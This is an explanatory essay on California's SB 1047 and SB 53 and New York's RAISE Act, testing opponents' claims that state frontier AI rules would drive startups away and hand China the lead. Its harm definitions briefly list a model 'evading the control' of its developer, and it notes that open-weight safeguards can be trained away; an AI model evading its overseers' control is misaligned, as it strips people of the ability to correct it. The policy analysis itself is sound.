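# The China race and innovation arguments against state AI safety bills in the United States

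## Which state bills were fought over, and what were the competing arguments?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York passed three bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law. Opponents argued that such state rules would drive AI companies away and hand the American lead in AI to China, and in 2025 they used the same argument in Washington to seek a federal ban on state AI laws. Supporters answered that a few companies were building systems that might one day help kill large numbers of people, and that Congress showed no sign of regulating them.

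### The three bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a company training a very large model to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

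Newsom then convened a working group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), relies mostly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

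Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, a common New York practice known as a chapter amendment. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the rewritten law closely tracks SB 53.

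The California dates below come from two entries in FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*. The date of New York's first step comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*.

- **February 7, 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **May 21, 2024:** The California Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- **August 28–29, 2024:** The Assembly passes an amended version and the Senate agrees to it.
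- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 7, 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **March 5, 2025:** The RAISE Act enters the New York Assembly.
- **May to July 2025:** Congress debates a moratorium, a ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate rejects it.
- **June 12, 2025:** The New York Senate passes the RAISE Act.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
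- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. About a week later, on December 19, Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which models, and which harms

A law about frontier models has to define which models it covers. All three bills start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) compares training compute to the steel in a car, which separates a truck from a sedan but is a poor guide to what either can do. Anjney Midha, who opposed the bill, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that campaigned against it. Training compute is a crude measure, but a developer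 can calculate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in testing, and may not show up even then.

The tests based on money are instead meant to leave out small companies. In SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

| Bill | Main size test | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes |
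| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost; a lower cost test for models distilled from a larger one | At least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or damages of $1 billion or more |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
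| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

Midha objected that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date. Because algorithms improve, he argued, a future model could match today's best with far less computing, and he concluded that the threshold would soon cover many small developers. But a fixed threshold would miss a model that matched today's frontier with much less computing. Newsom (2024) raised a similar concern in his veto message, writing that smaller, specialized models might turn out as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. Cheaper computing would indeed put 10^26 operations within reach of more companies. But SB 1047's main definition also required training to cost more than $100 million, so it would have excluded training runs whose price fell below that amount.

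The bills cover a narrow set of extreme harms. Every version includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as conduct by a model, with little or no human supervision, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 1047 separately named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as systems whose failure would endanger public health or safety. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. None of these definitions includes job losses, biased decisions or deepfakes. Wiener told people who wanted them covered that other California bills dealt with those problems.

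### Why states acted first, and what could stop them

In mid-2024 the United States had no federal statute on frontier models and little prospect of one. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Congress had held numerous hearings on AI regulation in 2023 and then mostly given up on acting until after the 2024 elections. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, but a later president could cancel it, and the Republican Party had promised in its platform to do so. The leading laboratories had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House and at international meetings.

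Wiener told a room of startup founders that he had no confidence Washington would act, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. He also reminded them that California had passed its 2018 privacy law after years of federal inaction, and said the law had not caused the exodus of companies that opponents predicted. Newsom partly agreed, even though he vetoed the bill. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially while Congress did nothing. A year later, he again cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework in his signing statement for SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes.

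Congress could end the fights over state bills through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules adopted from January 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress could override every state rule on a subject, or it could choose floor preemption, which removes state laws weaker than the federal one but leaves stricter ones in place. The proposed 2025 moratorium was unusual because it would have halted enforcement of state AI laws before Congress had written its own frontier statute. Its defenders complained of a "patchwork" of different state laws that one company would have to follow at once.

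Opponents can also challenge state AI laws in court. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that SB 1047 would violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine against state laws whose burden on interstate trade outweighs their local benefits. A court could strike down a law on that ground without an act of Congress. An executive order does less on its own. In 2026, after Trump's order and while the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, Cooley advised companies that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted.

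### Who took part, and what they had at stake

Two investors led the public campaign against SB 1047. a16z described itself as managing funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, including many startups and some makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, organized a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies, and Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" by large ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with large companies' own objections to the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found Google listed as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having concerns and IBM as fully opposed. It also noted that a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the companies the bill targeted.

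Meta had a particular reason to worry because it gave away its Llama models. It argued that developers would stop publishing models if the law held them responsible for what strangers later did with them. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offered to support the bill if Wiener made several amendments, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. The Nation (2024) reported that, by mid-August 2024, no major AI company supported the bill.

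Some companies relied on trade groups to argue for them. TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress worked against SB 1047, and every leading AI company either lobbied directly or belonged to such a group. Membership is weak evidence of what any one company wanted, as Transformer conceded. The California Chamber of Commerce represented business more broadly, and CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill.

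Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they helped develop and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice, by then renamed Encode, and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. None of these groups sold AI models, but they had their own commitments and funders. Goldman reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, a movement strongly concerned with the risk that AI could end humanity. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, used that connection to dismiss the bill's supporters. Some employees had a more direct interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, wanted legal protection for people who report such violations.

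Academic researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, backed the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, formerly of Google, opposed it.

The two governors had reasons to listen to both sides. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had an industry to protect and was also in the best position to regulate it. Hochul had fewer such companies to lose, and she could copy a California law. Lobbyists argued that state rules should be uniform and won changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul then called the result a "unified benchmark" for the country's leading tech states.

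### Three ways to frame a bill

A framing is a choice of which facts and values should decide an issue. Three framings recur in the fights over these bills.

Under the catastrophe framing, the purpose of a bill is to prevent mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control of an AI system. In SB 53, the California Legislature expressed concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions". Sponsors often used more everyday comparisons. For example, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts.

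The race argument against a bill is that it would make the United States lose its lead to China. On a website it set up, stopsb1047.com, a16z claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development".

Opponents who make the innovation argument say a bill would lead to the loss of startups, investment, research, open models or jobs. Midha also made this argument, saying, "Most startups will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries".

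Opponents usually combined the race and innovation claims, but the two rest on different assumptions. The innovation claim is that a state will lose companies. It requires that the law reach startups, or raise the price of something they depend on, and that they respond by leaving or shrinking. The rival that gains can be another state, such as Texas. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that other states would fill the void.

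The race claim is about the United States losing its lead in AI. It holds only if the law slows American AI development as a whole, Chinese developers are close enough behind to benefit, and they face no comparable slowdown of their own. A company moving from Palo Alto to Austin doesn't support this claim, because it is still in the United States. In its letter to Wiener, a16z warned of losing developers to "other states and countries—including China", but the corporate moves it cited from California were to places like Texas and North Carolina. Those moves could support only the innovation claim. A law might also slow work at OpenAI and Google without causing any startup to move, which would give the race claim some support even though California kept its companies.

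The China race and innovation arguments are most closely linked in the case of open-weight models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Startups build on open models because they are cheap, so if American developers released fewer of them, it could hurt Californian startups and help Chinese developers at the same time. But three of the top six open models already came from China, according to a ranking method Stoica had helped devise, even though no state frontier law was in force. Open models are also only one part of AI, so a country could lead in them without leading in AI overall.

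## Would a state AI safety law drive startups away?

The claim that a state AI safety law would drive startups away rests on four assumptions. The first is that the law affects small companies, either directly or through the larger models they build on. The second is that compliance costs about the same for companies of any size, so it burdens the smallest most. The third is that a company can avoid complying by moving to another state or country. The fourth is that the savings outweigh the reasons to stay, so some companies leave and some founders start elsewhere or not at all.

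The two sides argued over these steps in letters in the summer of 2024. Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 came out in June, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). On July 1, Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and a16z together, and a16z replied on August 2. On August 6, NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, wrote to the Assembly.

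Wiener kept amending the bill, so the dates matter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists no new version between July 3 and August 19, so a16z and NVCA were both writing about the July text. But NVCA attacked a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities that had already been removed from it.

### Which startups would a law cover?

Wiener's main answer was that SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and therefore only to large labs. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold largely meaningless, claiming that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on training. Its evidence was that investors had given many of them well over $100 million. But the bill measured the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to spend some of it on staff and on running its product. Most startups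 had raised far less. NVCA counted over 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised a total of $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each, and the largest funding rounds pull that average up.

Some startups raise enough money to train frontier models, though, and SB 1047 would have covered them. Its coverage depended on the cost of the model regardless of the company's size, so a startup with almost no revenue would have had the same duties as Google. a16z was right that the bill had no exemption for startups. SB 53 is less demanding for such a company because its heavier duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue.

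The letters also disagreed about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, so a startup would be more likely to approach the law's thresholds that way. The July text treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost. Wiener left this out of his $100 million shorthand, although he mentioned heavy fine-tuning elsewhere in his letter.

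a16z caught the omission but then overreached. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because the bill also dealt with "covered model derivatives", such as lightly fine-tuned copies. But the bill placed its main duties on a "developer", which it defined as whoever did the original training or did fine-tuning above the threshold. Derivatives came into it because the original developer had to consider what other people might do with its model. A startup that made a derivative would not have become a developer by doing so.

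Rising training compute was a16z's other reason for expecting the bill to reach startups. It wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded 3×10^25 operations, that none had 16 months earlier, and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. But 3×10^25 was the wrong threshold, because it applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model already over 10^26 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26.

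The worry was more justified for fine-tuning. Under the July text, a new state agency would have reset the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. With no minimum cost, the bill could also have come to cover smaller companies just because computing got cheaper. The final text dealt with both problems by adding a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

### One startup under five versions of the law

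A startup with $40 million in yearly revenue might spend $2 million on computing to fine-tune an open-weight model. In the worst case for the startup, the original model just passes both of SB 1047's tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, which implies a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, $2 million buys 2×10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

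| Law | What would bring the startup in | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations | No |
| SB 1047, final text | The same, at a cost of over $10 million | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Training a model with over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost | No |
| SB 53 | Training a model with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue | No |
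| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | No |

The lower cost test in the 2025 RAISE Act concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This startup is adjusting an existing model, so the test doesn't apply to it.

To come under the July text of SB 1047, the startup would have had to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning, three quarters of its revenue. The $10 million minimum in the final text would have made no difference at that price, because any company that reached the compute threshold would already have spent more than $10 million. The minimum would have mattered if computing became ten times cheaper. A company could then have reached the threshold for $3 million, so the startup would have been close to coverage under the July text but still far from it under the final one.

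The blogger Zvi, who supported SB 1047, summarized a late version of the bill as a similar test in *Guide to SB 1047*: a company needed to worry only if it trained a model with $100 million of computing, spent $10 million fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large computing cluster.

### What if the law covers the startup's supplier?

The law could still affect the startup through the company whose model it uses. Opponents feared that if Meta stopped publishing its models, startups unable to train their own would have nothing to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* predicted that the bill would reduce access to the most advanced models. The alliance's members included Meta and IBM as well as many startups.

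The July text gave them some grounds, because its ban on unsafe releases also covered harm that other people's derivatives of a model could cause. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away. Meta would therefore have found it harder than OpenAI to show that a very capable model was safe to release.

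Wiener said the bill's shutdown requirement applied only to models that a developer still controlled. a16z correctly noted that the definition of "full shutdown" applied this limit only to derivatives. But the July text counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text extended the limit to covered models themselves. It also replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

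The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 would have put similar pressure on the supplier, because it also banned unsafe releases. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, Meta could publish a large model as long as it published its plan for managing the risks and followed it.

If Meta did stop publishing its largest models, the startup would keep the copy it already had, since nobody can recall downloaded weights, but it would miss the next version. It could then switch to a smaller open model, use a foreign one, or pay a closed developer for access. A smaller model might do the job worse, and a closed developer could raise its prices. Losing access to new models is a more serious danger to startups than direct coverage, but it gives them no reason to leave California, because the models would be just as unavailable in Texas.

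The best evidence that a supplier might withdraw came from the European Union, where Meta decided in July 2024 not to release a new Llama model. a16z noted this decision and blamed EU regulation. Keeping an open model out of a single American state would be much harder, because Californians could download the weights from anywhere. A strict state law might therefore lead Meta to withhold a model from the whole country, or to release it anyway and accept the risk.

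The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warned Newsom that SB 1047 could hinder the use of open models, and cited its finding that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI. That figure covers AI of any kind, so it doesn't measure how many of those businesses depend on open models.

a16z raised one more indirect danger, that a startup might suddenly lose a model because the attorney general had it shut down. Under the July text a court could order a shutdown only if the model had already caused harm, such as injury or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Cloud companies would also have had to check the identity and plans of any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. The startup's $2 million would not have bought nearly that much.

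### How heavily would compliance weigh on a small company?

Besides the safety protocol and outside audit, SB 1047 would have required covered developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Much of that work depends more on the model than on the company's headcount, so the claim that compliance is largely a fixed cost is plausible. a16z argued that large software companies already had "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. NVCA made the same point about small teams that spend all their time on a product.

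Wiener replied that the large labs had already promised the White House to test their models for safety. If they were keeping that promise, the bill would have added little to their costs. But his reply also supports a16z's case, because a newcomer that had made no such promise would have had to build a testing program from scratch.

None of the three put a dollar figure on compliance. Suppose it cost $2 million a year. That is 2 percent of a $100 million training run, but 5 percent of the revenue of a $40 million startup. The startup would owe the money only if it had also found $100 million for a training run or tens of millions for fine-tuning, and by then compliance would be a small part of its budget. A high threshold spares the companies least able to afford a fixed cost, although the burden would still vary among the companies it covers.

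The July text also required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a knowingly false statement, which excludes a wrong prediction made in good faith.

a16z accepted most of that but argued that the officer would have to swear to things nobody could state precisely, such as how much harm a model might "reasonably" cause. Lawyers would then advise listing every conceivable danger, which would cost money and make the document less useful. Chris Lengerich, who founded the startup Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that perjury suited statements about the past, whereas a future jury might judge the risks of AI quite differently from him.

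Wiener's argument about jail was the stronger one. The objection about lawyers is harder to dismiss, and it would apply to honest companies as much as careless ones. a16z also claimed that developers would have to certify the risks before putting a product on the market, but the July text set the deadline at 30 days after release. The final text still required a signed statement of compliance but dropped the penalty of perjury.

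Wiener and a16z also disagreed about lawsuits. Wiener wrote that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. He argued that SB 1047 was narrower because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. a16z answered that software contracts often block such tort suits today, so the bill would add real liability.

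Wiener described his bill too favorably. The July text let the attorney general sue to enforce any provision and seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation, even if no catastrophe had occurred. The final text reserved that penalty for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat. A startup outside the bill's thresholds would not have faced these suits or penalties, and ordinary tort law would have applied to it with or without the bill.

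### Would moving out of California help?

Y Combinator argued that companies elsewhere would be free of SB 1047, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's privacy law does. He said a company could avoid it only by abandoning the world's fifth largest economy. Wiener (2024) repeated this argument in an August 11 letter to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California who had also predicted that companies would leave.

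a16z replied that the bill contained no such link to California, and on this point it had read the bill correctly. The July text defines a developer as a "person" that trains a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentions doing business in California, and the final text didn't add it. The closest either version comes is in defining critical infrastructure, where the failure of a system has to endanger safety or the economy "in the state". That narrows one of the harms and leaves open who has to comply. California's privacy law, by contrast, writes the condition into its definition of a covered business.

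a16z drew two conflicting conclusions from this silence. It argued that the bill was unconstitutional partly because it might bind developers with no connection to California. It also argued that courts presume a state law applies only within the state, so a developer could avoid the bill by moving. Only the second conclusion supports the claim that companies would leave, because they would gain nothing by moving if the bill applied to them everywhere.

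A court would probably have had to decide whether the bill applied to a company that left California. A company that trained its model in Texas could have argued that California's rules on training did not apply there. a16z's complaint that the bill regulated development itself, even of models that nobody sold, has some force here. The company would have had a weaker case once it offered the model to Californians, because the bill also restricted commercial and public use. Moving might therefore have freed it from some duties, but it would have had to give up its Californian customers to be reasonably sure of escaping the rest. Wiener said the bill already contained wording on this point, but it did not, and adding that wording would have removed much of the doubt.

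His reading would have kept rivals in Texas from undercutting California's companies. It would also have given every covered company a reason to consider withdrawing its product from California, which would hurt customers there even if no company moved its offices.

### Have companies left?

As evidence of the danger, a16z pointed to companies that had already moved or expanded outside California. Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a move to Houston in 2020, and in 2021 Tesla chose Austin for its headquarters and Apple announced a campus in North Carolina. California ranked ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023, and both San Francisco and San Jose lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. These facts support a general complaint about doing business in California, but no frontier AI law existed at the time. The companies a16z named were also large and long established, and the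 headline it cited about Hewlett Packard Enterprise attributed the move to cost savings and recruiting.

Investors kept putting large sums into California AI startups while SB 1047 was moving through the legislature, though some of them may have expected the bill to fail. Bay Area companies received over $27 billion in 2023, more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups, according to Bloomberg Law. NVCA reported that over 850 Californian AI startups had raised $31 billion in 2024 by early August. The two figures cover different areas, so they can't show a trend.

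NVCA used its numbers to show what California could lose. It argued that the state's budget was already in deficit and depended heavily on capital gains taxes, so losing even a few AI startups could reduce revenue. That is a reason to take seriously even a small risk that startups will leave, but it doesn't make them more likely to leave.

Wiener repeated that the privacy law had caused no exodus, and recalled that some people had declared Miami and Austin the new centers of technology before San Francisco "came roaring back". The privacy comparison partly supports him, because that law applies to many ordinary businesses and a frontier law applies to very few. But the privacy law regulates how companies handle personal data, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing its main product. No one can tell from California's growth how many more startups the state would have had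 without the privacy law.

Opponents cited Europe as a warning. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* noted that DigitalEurope, a technology trade group, had said in 2023 that the EU's AI Act could leave startups "regulated out of existence". This was a lobby's prediction about a law not yet in force. a16z's European examples were Meta's decision on Llama and Apple's decision to hold back some AI features. Neither company is a startup, and both withheld products rather than moving. The headline a16z cited also blamed Apple's delay on the EU's "big tech law", which is separate from the AI Act. Because the AI Act also covers many everyday uses of AI, even firm proof that it had harmed European startups would be weak evidence about the effects of a law whose coverage starts at 10^26 training operations.

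SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but total AI investment in California is a poor measure of its effect on startups. A few enormous funding rounds can raise the total while founders of small companies go elsewhere, and interest rates or the success of one laboratory can move it far more than a disclosure law can. Counting headquarters is also unreliable, because a company can keep its address in San Francisco and hire staff or train models in another state. Neither measure counts would-be founders who never start a company.

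Better evidence would come from companies close to the legal thresholds, such as a startup with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, or a larger company about to pass $500 million in annual revenue. If several of them moved their training out of California, or held back a model to stay below a threshold, that would support the innovation argument. But there are few such companies, and each has other reasons for its decisions.

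Even good data on SB 53 could not settle whether SB 1047 would have driven startups away. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no company ever paid for the audits it required or withheld a model because of its ban on unsafe releases. By design, SB 53 imposes lower costs on the companies it covers. If startups stay in California under SB 53, opponents of SB 1047 can reasonably answer that the state adopted a milder law than the one they had warned about.

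## Would a state AI safety law help China catch up?

The race argument holds only if the American lead is small, a state law would shorten it meaningfully, Chinese developers face no equal burden, and a shorter lead would be worse for the country than the risk the law removes.

Andreessen Horowitz said in its August 2024 letter to Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, and that this was therefore "the worst time" to add untested burdens. It argued that American companies had succeeded because they could research and publish freely until a product reached consumers.

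The argument is most convincing for open-weight models, because a ban on unsafe releases would most affect the companies that publish such models. If American companies stopped publishing them, businesses that wanted a cheap model they could run themselves would turn to Chinese ones. Programmers would then build their tools around the Chinese models, and American developers would lose revenue that helps fund their next models.

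In 2024 the answer depended partly on how good Chinese models would become, and by 2026 they were good. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese developer DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Kimi K3 took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that the United States must not slow itself down with excessive regulation.

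But Chinese open models gained this ground without the law that opponents said would help them. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 doesn't ban releases. Their appeal is more likely due to price, since businesses can run them for much less than American companies charge for access. Still, a strict law would probably push more American businesses toward Chinese models now than it would have in 2024, because good substitutes now exist. It's less clear that this would help China, since a business that downloads free weights and runs them on its own computers may not give the Chinese developer any money or data.

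### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The U.S. government's testing center, CAISI, reached a similar result in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model, the best Chinese one it had tested, about eight months behind leading U.S. models. CAISI estimated all the models' abilities together from their test results, using a formula in which the chance of a correct answer rises with the model's ability and falls with the question's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

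DeepSeek's own results made the model look only about two months behind because they came from different tests. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and the best American model scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are better evidence. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American industry, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

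Kimi K3 came out after that evaluation. Zvi, the blogger who supported SB 1047, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. He noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the score is weak evidence that China has sped up.

Other estimates compare test scores, which can make the lead look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, based on DeepSeek's 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 on a single set of tests. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a different index on which the best American model scored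 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 percent. New American models had come out in between, but most of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. If a test has become too easy, a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

The gap between open and closed models is a separate measure that is relevant to China because the best open-weight model is often Chinese. When it is, China as a whole can't be further behind than that model. The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure is therefore a good reason to take the race argument seriously.

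It may also understate the gap. Epoch AI put the average difference between open and closed models at 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Tests of hacking alone also show a gap, but they don't measure general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking tasks, and Tom's Hardware appears to have mistaken its figure for a gap in overall intelligence. British and American government testers used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 averaged 32 percent on that test, against 76 percent for the leading American models, according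 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A fair estimate of the general American lead in 2026 is four to eight months. A six-month delay could use up most or all of that lead, so the opponents' first premise holds reasonably well.

### How many weeks would a state law cost?

The delays in the next table are assumptions chosen to favor opponents of the laws. Each is the delay that would result if a company had finished a model, had prepared none of the paperwork, and released nothing until it had completed the duty.

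| Duty | Assumed delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 2 weeks | 12% | 6% |
| Reporting a serious incident | 1 week | 6% | 3% |
| Waiting for an outside audit | 6 weeks | 35% | 17% |
| All of these, one after another | 9 weeks | 52% | 26% |

Losing nine weeks would be serious, but the United States would still be about two months ahead in the worst case. At the pace Epoch measured, nine weeks amounts to 2.4 points on the index.

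Companies could do most of this work while a model is still in training. A company publishes a safety framework once and then revises it, and an incident report occupies only some of its staff. SB 1047 would have required an annual audit but didn't tie it to a model's release, and SB 53 requires no audit at all. Even under the table's assumptions, SB 53 would delay a company by three weeks only if it also had an incident to report.

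Repeated delays could add up. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and each release comes two weeks late. If the company works on the next model in the meantime, its lead shrinks by two weeks and then stays the same. If each delay also holds up the start of the next model, the company loses almost four weeks a year. A four-month lead would then last more than four years if nothing else changed.

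The bans on unsafe releases in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were a bigger threat to the US lead. A developer that could not show its best model was safe enough might have had to hold it back for months. It could have kept working on the next model, but without income from the one it was holding back. The race argument is therefore much stronger against those bills than against SB 53. But the bans would have caused the longest delays when a release posed the most danger.

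An American delay might also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they use distillation to imitate American models, because later releases would give them less to learn from. Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its model Kimi K3.

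Wiener's reply about voluntary commitments applies to speed as well as cost, since a company that was already testing its models had accepted most of the delay. Opponents can answer that a company is free to shorten a voluntary test when a rival gets close, and that a legal duty brings in lawyers who slow everyone down. Those are real drawbacks, but Wiener wanted to remove the freedom to shorten tests. Transformer quotes him saying that SB 1047 would make safety requirements "a matter of law rather than merely voluntary commitments".

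### What do Chinese developers have to comply with?

China began regulating AI nationally before the United States did. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists Chinese rules on data privacy from 2021, recommendation algorithms from 2022 and generative AI from 2023. The Chinese government's stated concerns include transparency, workers' rights and keeping AI in line with "core socialist values".

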